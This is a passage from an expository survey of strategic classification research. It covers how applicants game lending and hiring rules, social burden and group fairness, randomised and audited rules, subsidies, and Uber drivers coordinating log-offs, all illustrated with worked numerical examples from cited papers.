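Exact responses also make stable points (rules that retraining leaves unchanged) fragile. Suppose true scores are evenly spread and a lender starts with a cutoff of 600 and keeps retraining. Applicants who game gather at the cutoff. At first most of them are bad borrowers, so the lender keeps raising the cutoff. At about 610, half of them are good borrowers, and if everyone games, the lender has no reason to change the cutoff again. But if one applicant in a hundred never games, a few good borrowers are left between 600 and 610 with no bad ones among them. The lender lowers the cutoff to 600 to accept them,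 and the cycle starts again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in a one-feature setting like this, no stable point exists if a random share of people, however small, never change their files.

Their last objection is that the standard model makes firms too strict. They compare it with other models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and nobody does worse when the bar drops. Under mild conditions, the firm sets no higher a bar in these models than in the standard one. The social burden, which is the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to be accepted, is therefore no higher either.

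As an alternative, Jagadeesan and colleagues propose noisy response, in which each person misreads the rule by a random amount and then responds perfectly to the misreading. With a cutoff θ, the person picks the *y* that makes

*f*_{θ+ξ}(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

as large as possible, where the misreading ξ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Take three applicants with a true score of 605 who face a cutoff of 620. One reads it as 612, stops there and fails. Another reads 624, overshoots and gets in. The third reads 630 and gives up, because 25 points would cost more than 2 units.

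With noisy response, the spike and the gap disappear. There is always a rule that no small adjustment would improve, judged on the data that rule produces, even if some people never game. In simulations, the firm's best cutoff falls as σ grows, since a high cutoff works only if good applicants reliably reach it. As σ shrinks to zero, the model approaches the standard one. A firm could estimate σ by asking people what they believe the rule is, without first trying out harmful rules on them. Jagadeesan and colleagues did not fit the model to data on real responses, so the main support for the model is that it avoids predictions that look wrong.

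In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) found errors that lean in a particular direction, whereas noisy response assumes that misreadings average out. In September 2024, they recruited 100 people through the survey platform Prolific, with quotas for education and gender to match the United States. Participants advised a family member on how to divide ten hours of preparation for a college application that an AI system would judge. Some saw two features, a résumé and a cover letter, while others also saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile. A bar chart showed the true weight of each feature. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature added 5 points to it, each of the next four added 2.5, and each hour after that added 1.

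| Version of the task | Participants | Found the best division |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four features, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two features, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four features, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the weights were unequal, participants spent too little time on the most important feature. The average shortfall was 2.1 hours with two features and 4.1 hours with four. In the hardest version, 18 people spent time on the LinkedIn profile, although every hour would have helped more elsewhere. When the weights were similar, those who erred favoured the résumé, which started with the lower score.

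Each version had only about 25 participants, who earned an hourly rate for a hypothetical task. Real applicants have more at stake and might try harder. But they seldom get an accurate chart of the weights, and most participants failed to use one well once the weights differed.

If a firm makes no allowance for gaming, such errors help it when the people who fall short are mostly unqualified and harm it when they are mostly qualified. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh also give an example in which a firm knows about the bias, adjusts its rule, and still does worse than it would with perfectly rational applicants. *Beyond Rational Illusion* proposes training rules on responses that follow prospect theory, an account from behavioural economics of how people misjudge gains, losses and risks.

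### Adding chance on purpose

A firm can also introduce randomness itself. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies rules that assign each file a probability of acceptance. If that probability rises slowly enough with the score, gaining extra points isn't worth the effort.

Acceptance is worth 2 units to the lender's applicants and a point costs them 0.1, so nobody buys points if each one adds at most 5 percentage points to the chance of acceptance. The lender could reject everyone up to 590, accept everyone from 610, and raise the chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points per point in between. If every 20-point stretch holds a tenth of all applicants, evenly spread, the lender misjudges about 2.5% of applicants and nobody spends anything. With a cutoff of 620, the lender misjudges nobody, but good borrowers between 600 and 620 spend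 an average of 1 unit each.

Braverman and Garg define efficiency as the firm's accuracy minus what qualified people spend, on a scale where acceptance is worth 1. By this measure, the cutoff of 620 loses 5 percentage points and the graded rule loses 2.5. They prove that, for a broad class of costs on a single feature, some rule achieves the highest possible efficiency without anyone changing their file.

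Randomness can also improve accuracy if the firm cannot raise its threshold. Suppose a test has two possible results. Half the candidates are qualified and get the top result. The rest are unqualified, but can fake the top result with effort equal to half the value of acceptance. Any published rule without randomness misjudges half the candidates. A firm that accepts everyone with the top result and half of those with the bottom one removes the incentive to fake, and judges 75% of candidates correctly.

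The firm has to stick to its randomised rule, even though once nobody games, the lender can trust the files and would do better to switch to a plain cutoff of 600. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists for every randomised rule that is more accurate than the best rule without randomness. The law may also forbid a firm to treat identical applicants differently. And applicants must not know the outcome of the draw when they prepare their files, unlike in Hutton and colleagues' method.

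Noise in the features has a similar effect without requiring a promise. A student's SAT score depends partly on luck, such as how well they slept, so cramming only improves the odds of passing a fixed cutoff. In the two-result example, suppose that unqualified candidates get the top result half the time by luck and qualified ones always do. A plain rule that accepts the top result is again 75% accurate, and faking is again not worthwhile. If no one gamed the rule, noise could only make the firm less accurate. Braverman and Garg suggest that policymakers may find it easier to restrict what a firm can see than to make it ignore what it has seen. Their examples are small and constructed, so they show that noise can help but give little evidence of how often it would.

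### Effort that changes the person

So far, applicants' efforts to raise their scores have been useless to the lender. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan model features as the result of effort. People choose how to divide their effort between activities, the activities produce the features, and the evaluator sees and rewards only the features. The evaluator wants only some kinds of effort.

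Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to a student's test score and 2 to their homework score, while an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score only. If the school grades only homework, students will copy. If it adds the two scores, an hour of studying earns 4 points and an hour of copying earns 3, so students will study. But suppose students can also cheat in a way that adds 3 points an hour to both scores. Then no weighting of the two scores makes studying the better use of an hour. The basic obstacle, according to Kleinberg and Raghavan, is that no rule can induce the desired effort if people can get better features by shifting that effort into something undesired.

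Their agents always want a higher score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adapts the model to accept-or-reject decisions, where people aim only for a reasonably high chance of passing. It also allows people to be wrong about the rule or about what causes what.

A firm can also be wrong about causes. For example, a lender might see whether applicants have savings and whether they have a long credit-card history. In its old files, half of the applicants have savings, and 90% of them repaid, compared with 60% of those without. Half have long histories, and 80% of them also have savings, compared with 20% of those with short histories. So 84% of people with long histories repaid, compared with 66% of people with short ones, which means both features predict repayment.

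Acceptance is again worth 2 units. Renting a place on someone else's old card costs 0.5 units and building up savings costs 1.5, so everyone will meet whichever requirement the lender sets. A rented history doesn't improve anyone's ability to repay. If savings help people repay by carrying them through a bad month, requiring savings raises repayment to 90%. But if careful people both save and repay, and the savings themselves make no difference, careless people who save up to qualify will still repay only 60% of the time.

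| Requirement | Repayment in old files, with and without it | After everyone meets it, if savings cause repayment | After everyone meets it, if carefulness causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long card history | 84% and 66% | 75% | 75% |
| Savings | 90% and 60% | 90% | 75% |

The lender's old files look the same whether a savings requirement produces better borrowers or only a more expensive form of gaming, so the lender can't learn which is true by collecting more of the same data. It would have to test the effect of saving, for instance by helping randomly chosen applicants to save and comparing their repayment rate with that of the other applicants.

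Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that this difficulty is general. Any procedure for designing rules that induce improvement must also solve a non-trivial causal inference problem, which means working out what causes what. They prove a similar result for designing cost functions that meet the requirements of earlier work. In the standard model, by contrast, a firm that knows the costs can find a good rule from old files alone.

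Some newer work assumes an answer to the causal question. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* assumes that people who reach a new set of features do as well as those who had them all along. This holds for savings in the first case above but not in the second. Under this assumption, the best cutoff on a single feature is the one for honest files, the one for pure gaming, or somewhere between them. For the lender, that range is 600 to 620, because some people who raise their scores become good borrowers in the process.

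If the firm can't estimate how much people improve, the same assumptions imply that the best rule for pure gaming makes no more mistakes than the best rule for honest files. So a firm choosing between them can safely use the gaming rule, which is stricter. In a test on census income data, a rule that ignored how people respond misjudged 40.6% of them, one that allowed only for gaming misjudged 19.5%, and one that also allowed for improvement misjudged 6.4%. This last rule did best on four of the five datasets. But the outcomes after people responded were simulated under the paper's assumption, so the tests can't show whether that assumption holds.

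### Making honest effort the better bargain

Even a firm that knows which changes are real improvements has to give people enough reason to make them, because gaming usually takes less effort. If applicants face a single decision and nobody checks their claims, they'll game the decision rather than improve.

One way to discourage dishonesty is to audit applicants. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, applicants respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by what they lose if caught, so a firm could get the same level of honesty from frequent checks with mild penalties or rare checks with severe ones. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who cares about everyone's welfare prefers frequent checks with mild ones.

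Repeated decisions are another remedy, because skill lasts and gaming has to be paid for again each time. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, model a ladder of tests on which people can go up, stay or fall back. A person keeps a fraction γ of their skill from one round to the next and values the next round at a fraction β of the present one. If a unit of skill costs *c*⁺, buying it now saves γ*c*⁺ of work next round, which is worth βγ*c*⁺ today. The real price of improvement is therefore

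(1 − βγ)*c*⁺.

If the effective cost of a unit of skill is more than the cost of gaming, nobody improves, whatever the tests look like. Suppose β and γ are both 0.8 and gaming costs 0.4. A unit of skill that costs 0.8 has an effective cost of only 0.288, so people may improve even though the skill costs twice as much as gaming. If the skill costs 1.5, its effective cost is 0.54, and people game instead.

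Forgetting still limits how high people can climb by honest effort alone. Huang and colleagues find that the limit disappears if each level also gives a "leg-up", a boost to skill from better teaching or resources, provided the reward for each level is large enough and gaming is not too easy. They space the levels so that the boost at each one exactly makes up for what people forget there. An easier test would let people game their way up and rely on the boost to raise their skill, while a harder one would make them keep working just to stay at their level.

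The design depends on the firm knowing its applicants well. Huang and colleagues simulated people whose starting skills followed the distribution of American credit scores, and gave the firm wrong estimates of their traits. Overestimating how much skill people keep by 10% reduced the firm's payoff by 82% and left everyone gaming, while underestimating it by 30% reduced the payoff by 0.2%. Overestimating people's patience by 10% reduced the payoff by 33%. The firm did much better when it underestimated both traits than when it overestimated them.

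## What the firm's caution costs individuals, and which groups pay most

With its cutoff at 620, the lender makes no mistakes, but an applicant with a true score of 605 has to spend 1.5 units to gain fifteen points that make her no better at repaying. The firm's payoff leaves this spending out, so a firm that maximises its payoff ignores the money and effort applicants spend.

### What qualified people have to pay

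Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, introduced the social burden to count this spending. In symbols, for a rule *f*:

*B*(*f*) = E[ lowest cost *c*(*x*, *y*) of any accepted file *y*, given that the person is qualified ].

Suppose half of the lender's applicants are good borrowers, and true scores near the cutoff are evenly spread, with a tenth of all applicants in every 20-point range. Each added point still costs an applicant 0.1 units, and a loan is worth 2 units.

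| Cutoff | Wrong decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10% | 0 |
| 610 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 620 | 0% | 0.20 |
| 630 | 5% | 0.45 |

The burden grows with the square of the increase in the cutoff, because a higher cutoff affects more people and burdens each of them more. Raising the cutoff from 600 to 610 removes half of the mistakes but imposes only a quarter of the burden of raising it to 620. Beyond 620, both the lender and good borrowers do worse.

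At a cutoff of 630, a good borrower at 605 would have to spend 2.5 units to reach it, which is more than the loan is worth to her. She spends nothing, but the social burden still includes those 2.5 units. Milli and colleagues chose this definition because it doesn't depend on how people respond, and they doubt that people respond as well as the model assumes. They also leave unqualified people out of the measure, since a loan may do lasting harm to someone who can't repay it.

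The main theorem is that a firm can't become more accurate than the best non-strategic rule without raising the social burden. The theorem assumes that everyone has some chance of being qualified. It also assumes that moving to a file with a better predicted outcome always has a cost, that this cost is higher when the target is better or the starting point is worse, and that moving to a worse file is free.

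1. As in Hardt and colleagues' argument for a single threshold, only the cheapest accepted file matters, so every rule is equivalent to a bar, here on the predicted chance of being qualified.
2. Without gaming, the most accurate bar is 50%. With gaming, a bar below 50% lets in only additional people who are more likely to be unqualified than qualified, so it can't be more accurate. Any rule that beats the 50% bar must therefore use a higher one.
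3. A higher bar never makes acceptance cheaper for anyone. If it changes the firm's accuracy, it must also shut out some people who could afford the old bar. Each of them has some chance of being qualified, so the average cost for qualified people rises.

Under the theorem, a firm can reasonably set its bar anywhere from the non-strategic optimum, τ₀, to the bar that is most accurate under gaming, τ\*. For the lender, these are 600 and 620. Milli and colleagues criticise earlier work for considering only the two ends of this range. A university might drop a standardised test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if the test hardly improves its choices. A disaster relief organisation might prefer a bar in the middle, because people in need can't easily change their files, but each false claim uses up aid that someone else needs.

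A firm can also choose a lower bar that is still an equilibrium. Under mild conditions, the stable points form an interval that ends at τ\*. For the lender, the interval runs from 610 to 620, and the social burden at 610 is a quarter of what it is at 620. But Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that such stable points can vanish if even a few people never game.

### Credit scores of black and white borrowers

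Raising the cutoff adds more to a group's burden when more of its qualified members score below it. Suppose 40% of one group's good borrowers and 20% of another's are below the cutoff. Raising it by one point then adds 0.4 times the cost of gaining a point to the first group's burden, and 0.2 times that cost to the second's. Milli and colleagues call the difference between the groups' burdens the social gap. They prove that it widens as the cutoff rises if one group's good borrowers have systematically lower predicted chances of repaying and the cost function meets a mild condition that every linear cost satisfies.

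They checked this on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Lenders typically require a score of 58 on this scale for prime-rate loans. Borrowers counted as defaulting if they were at least 90 days late on some debt within the next 18 to 24 months. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. At every score, the share of those who repaid with that score or lower was at least as high among black borrowers as among white ones.

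Milli and colleagues then assumed that each extra point costs a fixed amount and calculated the social gap for every cutoff from 0 to 100. The gap grew with the cutoff at every cost they assumed, and it grew faster when the cost was higher. It grew faster still when they assumed that each point costs black applicants more. They made this assumption because paying off debt raises a score, and lower wages make debt harder to pay off.

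The study uses real scores but assumes how much money or effort it takes to gain a point, since nobody had measured this. It is good evidence that the groups differ in the way the theorem requires, but it can't show how large the gap is in money or effort.

### When points cost one group more

Two groups can also have identical scores, but one may find it harder to raise them. Wealthy people can buy followers on social media, while others have to win them one at a time. Milli and colleagues also cite a study of universities that gave new parents of either sex an extra year before their tenure decision. The policy widened the gap between the shares of men and women who got tenure, possibly because women still did more of the childcare, so men could use more of the extra year for research.

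Suppose the lender's applicants belong to two equally large groups with the same spread of true scores. Raising a score by one point costs 0.1 units in group A and 0.2 in group B, so for the value of a loan, applicants can gain 20 points in group A but only 10 in group B. The lender would judge everyone correctly with a cutoff of 620 for group A and 610 for group B. If it has to use the same cutoff for both, it will misjudge some applicants.

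| Cutoff | True scores wrongly accepted in group A | True scores wrongly rejected in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 610 | 590 to 600 | none |
| 615 | 595 to 600 | 600 to 605 |
| 620 | none | 600 to 610 |

With a cutoff of 615, the lender accepts a bad borrower from group A with a true score of 597 and rejects a good one from group B with a true score of 603. Good borrowers in group B who are accepted spend twice as much as those in group A to gain the same number of points. The burden on group B is twice that on group A at every cutoff, so raising the cutoff widens the gap between the two burdens.

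Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, proved that the errors follow this pattern in general. They consider a firm that knows both groups' costs, must use one rule for everyone, and wants to minimise any weighted sum of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. If group B's costs are at least as high as group A's for every move, a sensible firm never wrongly rejects anyone in group A and never wrongly accepts anyone in group B. It can choose only how to trade wrong acceptances in group A against wrong rejections in group B. The result holds for any increasing cost function when there is a single feature, and for linear costs when there are several.

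Hardt and colleagues' result of near-perfect accuracy doesn't carry over to groups that differ in how easily they can raise their scores. An apparent score of 615 could belong to someone in group A who started at 595 or someone in group B who started at 605, and the firm isn't allowed to treat them differently.

Hu and colleagues use "cost" broadly. Their model treats a test-preparation course as more expensive for a poor family, even at the same price, because it takes a larger part of the family's budget. Unlike Milli and colleagues, they don't let people trade one strength for another. A student can take a course to raise her test score, but she can't get a higher score in exchange for a worse extracurricular record. Despite this difference, both groups of researchers independently concluded that strict bars burden the disadvantaged group more.

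### How a subsidy can leave everyone worse off

Subsidizing group B's high costs may not help the group, because the firm will take the subsidy into account when it sets its cutoff. Suppose most applicants near the cutoff belong to group B, so the lender chooses 610 and judges everyone in that group correctly. It then offers to pay half of group B's costs. A point now costs 0.1 units in both groups, so the lender can raise its cutoff to 620 and judge everyone in both groups correctly.

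| Applicant | Without the subsidy (cutoff 610) | With the subsidy (cutoff 620) |
|---|---|---|
| Group B, true score 605 | gets in for 1 unit | gets in for 1.5 units |
| Group B, true score 610 | gets in for nothing | gets in for 1 unit |
| Group A, true score 605 | gets in for 0.5 units | gets in for 1.5 units |
| Group A, true score 595 | gets in for 1.5 units | stays out |

No applicant in either group gains. People in group B pay half as much for each point but need ten more points, and people in group A need ten more points at the old price. Only the lender can benefit, and it does if the mistakes it avoids are worth more to it than the subsidy.

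Hu and colleagues give an example in which the firm also chooses the size of the subsidy. Features run from 0 to 1, and people are qualified from 0.4 in group A and from 0.3 in group B. The thresholds differ because the recorded feature may understate what disadvantaged people can do. Without a subsidy, the firm sets its bar at 0.398, judges everyone in group B correctly and wrongly accepts people in group A between 0.272 and 0.4. If it can offer a subsidy, it pays 44% of group B's costs and raises the bar to 0.546. It then no longer wrongly accepts anyone in group A, but it wrongly rejects people in group B between 0.3 and 0.348. Its mistakes fall from 6.4% of all applicants to 2.4%. A person in group B who starts at 0.35 is accepted either way, but her own cost roughly doubles with the subsidy, from 47% to 99% of what acceptance is worth.

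This effect isn't rare. Hu and colleagues also found it with linear costs and a firm that counts wrong rejections as twice as bad as wrong acceptances. In some cases, both groups and the firm would prefer that nobody could change their features. A firm can avoid the harm from a subsidy by continuing to judge people as it did before offering it.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on what it pays for. In Hu and colleagues' model, it pays for gaming. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) considers a subsidy that lowers only the cost of genuine improvement. More people then improve, and the system's own payoff can rise. As the subsidy grows, the social cost to both groups falls towards zero, and so does the gap between them. A lender might therefore do better to match its applicants' savings than to subsidize gaming with credit cards.

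### Learning the rule from friends

Groups can also differ in what they know. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models a firm that keeps its scoring rule secret and people who work it out from the files and scores of others in their own group. The firm picks the rule that produces the most genuine improvement, added up over both groups, but one group can still end up with lower true quality than it started with.

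Suppose only savings affect repayment, but the lender also looks at how many credit cards people hold. In group A, each extra unit of savings goes with two fewer cards, and in group B it goes with two more. People in group A need half as much effort to change their features as people in group B. Under Bechavod and colleagues' assumptions, the rule that produces the most total improvement adds 3 points for each unit of savings and subtracts 2 for each card.

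In group A, people see that a friend with one more unit of savings scores 7 points higher, so they save more. In group B, the friend with one more unit of savings also has two more cards and scores 1 point lower. People there can't separate the effect of savings from the effect of cards, because they have never seen one without the other. They conclude that it is better to have less of both, so they save less.

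The lender accepts the harm to group B because group A responds so strongly that its improvement outweighs the loss. Bechavod and colleagues prove that this can't happen if changing is about equally hard for both groups, or if what the groups know hardly overlaps. If people in group B had full information, they would cut up some cards. Publishing the rule would therefore help here, which fits Ghalme and colleagues' finding that secrecy was hardest on people with few connections.

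### Fairness constraints that backfire

Many firms already try to treat groups equally, commonly by adding a penalty during training for differences between groups, such as in their acceptance rates. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) compared rules trained this way with ordinary ones and found that the fairer rule can become the less fair of the two once people respond to it.

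Suppose the lender always accepts a larger share of group A than of group B, but the gap depends on the lowest true score that gets in. The gap is 15 percentage points at 580, 20 at 590, 18 at 600 and 14 at 610. On honest files, 600 is the most accurate cutoff, but the lender raises it to 610 to be fairer. Applicants in both groups then learn they can add 20 points to their scores.

| Rule | Difference in acceptance rates on honest files | Difference once people game |
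|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cutoff of 600 | 18 points | 15 points |
| Fairer cutoff of 610 | 14 points | 20 points |

Gaming lowers the effective cutoffs to 580 and 590, and the groups differ most at 590. The higher cutoff had made the rule fairer by excluding people from group A who were just above 600. But they are also closest to the higher cutoff, so they can easily game their way past it.

Estornell and colleagues prove that, for rules with a single threshold and under mild conditions on the data, this reversal occurs for some range of gaming budgets exactly when the fairer rule has the higher threshold. A firm that becomes fairer by lowering its threshold, which admits more of the disadvantaged group, avoids the reversal. They also tested two leading methods for training fair rules on several standard datasets. Reversals were common and occurred mostly where the theory predicted them.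 Neither rule in these comparisons accounted for gaming, so a firm could avoid the reversal by measuring fairness after people respond.

Two groups can also be accepted at the same rate and still face different costs. If groups A and B have the same scores, any single cutoff accepts the same share of honest files from each, but gaining a point still costs group B twice as much. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, proved that rules with equal selection rates can still leave the disadvantaged group with higher costs, whether the groups differ in their features or in their costs. They proposed limiting the difference in costs directly during training, which lowered the minority group's costs on credit-score and census income data.

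They also question whether firms should always try to stop gaming. They cite reports that social media platforms' automated moderation has suppressed posts by Black activists merely for mentioning race. An activist who replaces words with a screenshot changes the post's features without changing whether it is offensive. In the standard model that is gaming, but here it corrects the platform's mistake, so making it harder would only increase the harm to the activist.

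### Better workers who are worse off

A stricter firm might do people some good when their effort produces real skill. Somerstep and colleagues model a labour market in which the employer sees only a noisy test result. A worker trains if the wage, multiplied by how much training raises the chance of being hired, is more than the cost of training.

Somerstep and colleagues compare an employer that anticipates workers' decisions about whether to train with one that only reacts, repeatedly adjusting its hiring bar to fit the current workforce. If a bad hire costs almost nothing, the reactive employer hires nearly everybody, so hardly anyone has a reason to train. The anticipating employer sets a bar that makes training worthwhile. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions on wages and profits, an employer that anticipates gets a higher payoff and a more skilled workforce.

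Anticipating how people will respond can also prevent a form of discrimination. Suppose two groups have the same training costs and the same test results at each skill level, but the employer expects few skilled workers in one of them. It may then set a standard for that group that makes training not worthwhile, and its expectation comes true. A reactive employer can keep repeating this pattern. An employer that anticipates the response, and can tell skilled workers from unskilled ones well enough, has a reason to get both groups to train.

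More skill doesn't mean that workers are better off, however. Suppose the wage is 1, and under the reactive employer's bar a trained worker has a 95% chance of getting hired and an untrained one has a 60% chance. A worker whose training would cost 0.5 doesn't train and can expect to earn 0.6. The anticipating employer sets a stricter bar, which lowers those chances to 85% and 20%. The worker now trains, because that leaves her with an expected 0.35 rather than 0.2. The employer gains a skilled worker, but her expected payoff is 0.25 lower than it was under the reactive employer.

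Somerstep and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated a more realistic market with many skill levels. The anticipating employer usually produced more qualified workers, but the workers' total welfare was higher under the reactive one. When training costs differed between groups and competing employers set wages, anticipation no longer reduced discrimination noticeably. Because the markets are invented, the results don't measure how often real workers lose, but they do show that workers' rising skill doesn't prove an employer's policy is good for them.

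### Remedies and their limits

Disadvantaged groups can sometimes seek fairness for themselves by moving first, but most proposals so far are for changes the firm would make. The simplest is to give each group its own threshold. With a cutoff of 620 for group A and 610 for group B, the lender would judge everyone correctly, and no good borrower in either group would have to spend more than 2 units. Hu and colleagues point out that firms can very rarely apply different rules to different groups, especially if the law protects the characteristic that defines them. Bechavod and colleagues note that regulators often require a single rule because they fear practices such as redlining, in which lenders refuse loans to particular neighbourhoods. The lender would also need to know each group's costs, which nobody has measured for credit scores.

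Another proposal is to set the passing score so that people improve instead of gaming. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can do either, where improvement takes more effort but usually raises the score further. Suppose cheating on a test adds up to 10 points and studying adds 20. A student who is 5 points short will cheat. If the school raises the passing score by 10 points, she is 15 points short and has to study to pass. But a student who was 15 points short and would have studied is now 25 points short, and may give up.

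In this model, a firm that anticipates people's choices to improve or cheat sets stricter bars, mainly to get unqualified people to improve. A firm that ignores these choices and imposes a fairness constraint may weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. For example, a lower bar for that group puts more of its members in a position to pass by cheating. The incentive can weaken even if both groups now have the same opportunities and differ only because of past disadvantage. In simulations based on credit-score statistics, a firm that anticipated people's choices could satisfy the same fairness constraint and keep the incentive to improve.

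These results depend on the generous assumptions that everyone has the means to choose either option, that improvement always makes a person qualified, and that the firm may set a separate threshold for each group, which is often illegal. A higher threshold can still place a heavy burden on people who were already qualified.

Individual fairness requires a firm to treat similar people similarly, and a fixed cutoff can't do that when people game it. With a cutoff of 620, an applicant at 601 spends 1.9 units and gets the loan, while one at 599 spends nothing and doesn't. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, proved that every fixed cutoff that separates people at all creates a jump like this in both what people spend and what they get. They suggest drawing the cutoff at random from a range, so that similar people have similar chances and similar expected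 spending.

Zuo and Khalili measured unfairness as the largest difference between two people's chances relative to how much the people differ. On 5,000 simulated applicants with realistic credit scores, random cutoffs reduced unfairness from 4.4 to 0.1, while the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On the records of 18,692 law students, unfairness fell from 3.2 to 0.6, but the F1 score dropped from 0.68 to 0.59. The difference in acceptance rates between black and white applicants in the credit data stayed at about 35 percentage points. An extra constraint could reduce this difference, but it required separate thresholds again and lowered accuracy further.

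Random cutoffs also make people's chances similar, but not their outcomes. In this model, people respond to the cutoff after the firm draws it, so in any draw someone still narrowly misses it.

A promise to treat similar people alike can also create a new way to game the firm's decisions. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an applicant then only needs to resemble somebody the firm has already accepted. A job seeker can copy the structure of a successful candidate's résumé without working out the rule. The standard model misses this imitation because it assumes that each person responds only to the rule. Lv and colleagues train rules on simulated imitators and report that this makes decisions about similar people more consistent. But people can only copy accepted applicants they know about, so a group with few accepted applicants would presumably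 gain less from imitation.

If the lender audited applicants for bought points, it could leave its cutoff at 600 instead of raising it. An applicant just below 600 can buy the points he needs for almost nothing, and the loan is worth 2 units to him. If he loses the loan and pays a penalty of 3 units when caught, he ends up 5 units worse off than if he had escaped detection, so a 40% chance of detection is enough to deter him. Good borrowers no longer need to buy any points.

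But audits sometimes flag honest people, as Ebrahimi and Franceschetti stress. If an honest applicant is a twentieth as likely to be flagged as a cheat, the lender wrongly accuses 2% of good borrowers, who lose 5 units each. That averages 0.1 units per good borrower, half the social burden of a cutoff of 620. If an honest applicant is a tenth as likely to be flagged, the two burdens are equal. The audit's burden falls entirely on the few good borrowers it wrongly flags, while the higher cutoff's burden is spread over everyone just above 600 and is twice as large per point for group B. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also cite evidence that the risk of an audit is uneven across groups.

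They recommend the least auditing that deters gaming. More auditing would only add false accusations, because there are no cheats left to catch, and enough false accusations would stop honest people from applying. They also find that audits add little when a firm can separate good applicants from bad ones just by raising its bar, as the lender can. That comparison includes correct decisions and the cost of audits and false accusations, but not what good borrowers spend to clear the higher bar. If that spending is included, an accurate audit may be worth having even for a firm that can separate applicants without one.

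## How update speed decides who moves first

Ride-hailing drivers who log off together to raise fares reverse the order of the standard model, because they move first and the pricing algorithm responds. Uber, for example, adds a surge fee when drivers are scarce and gives drivers a share of it.

### Drivers who logged off together

In *Hands on the Wheel*, Mohlmann and Zalmanson (2017) studied how drivers cope with management by software. They found drivers guessing how the system worked, resisting it, switching to other systems and gaming it. The team interviewed drivers in London and New York and analysed 1,012 items from the forum UberPeople.net, according to a 2017 University of Warwick summary, *Uber drivers are gaming the system and even going offline en masse*. One driver wrote on the forum, "Guys stay logged off until surge." When another warned that Uber would find out, the first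 replied that the company already knew, because it happened every week.

These posts are good evidence that drivers tried to organise log-offs, but weaker evidence that fares rose as a result. Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, quotes Zalmanson as having found "some incidents" in which drivers tried to coordinate. In a more detailed case that Youn reports, drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, told a local television station that they turned off their apps five minutes before a plane landed and turned them back on once the surge had reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19. Uber replied that the practice was neither widespread nor allowed, and that the company had technical safeguards against it.

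A few weeks later, Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes around the world. Late in the evening at Reagan airport, fares repeatedly jumped for short periods, with no apparent relation to the number of passengers landing. They found similar patterns in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. The researchers couldn't see how many drivers were online, so drivers logging off is only the likely explanation for those cities.

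They also used a game with two drivers to work out when logging off is profitable. In one example, the base fare is $10, and a surge fee of up to $5 grows with the share of customers the online drivers can't serve. A driver who stays online is sure of a customer, while one who logs off alone gets only the leftover demand.

| What the two drivers do | Quiet evening (1.2 customers on average) | Busy evening (1.8 customers on average) |
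|---|---|---|
| Both stay online | $6.00 each | $9.00 each |
| One logs off | $2.17 for that driver, $10.83 for the other | $9.78 for that driver, $12.22 for the other |
| Both log off | $9.00 each | $13.50 each |

On the busy evening, each driver earns more by logging off, whatever the other does. On the quiet evening, each earns more by staying online, so they end up with $6 each instead of the $9 they would have earned if both had logged off. Logging off pays less often if customers give up when fares rise.

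The drivers need the algorithm to react fast enough to detect the shortage, but not so fast that the surge ends the moment they come back online. Their return ends the shortage, so they must accept a ride before the algorithm reacts again and lowers the fare. In this respect they differ from a leader in a Stackelberg game, who faces the follower's complete response.

### The slower side leads

Zrnic and colleagues divide time into epochs to formalize the idea that the slower side leads. In each epoch the slower side moves once, and the faster side then moves τ times. If τ is large, the faster side finishes adapting early in the epoch, and the slower side faces the finished response for nearly all of it. The slower side therefore does best to choose its move with that response in mind, as a leader does.

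Zrnic and colleagues call a firm proactive if it updates its rule less often than individuals update their behaviour, and reactive if it updates more often. In the standard model, every firm is proactive because individuals respond immediately.

The rational choice for an individual depends on which kind of firm they face. For example, a spammer who rewrites his messages once a week might have two drafts. The first exploits a gap in the current filter and gets 1,000 clicks an hour until the email provider retrains the filter, and 50 an hour afterwards. The second looks more like an ordinary newsletter and gets 300 clicks an hour before retraining and 200 afterwards.

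| When the provider retrains | Clicks in a week, first draft | Clicks in a week, second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Months later | 168,000 | 50,400 |
| After two hours | 10,300 | 33,800 |

The first draft is the best response to the current filter whether the provider is proactive or reactive, but it is the better choice only against a proactive one. Against a reactive provider, the spammer should pick the draft that leads to the most favourable new filter.

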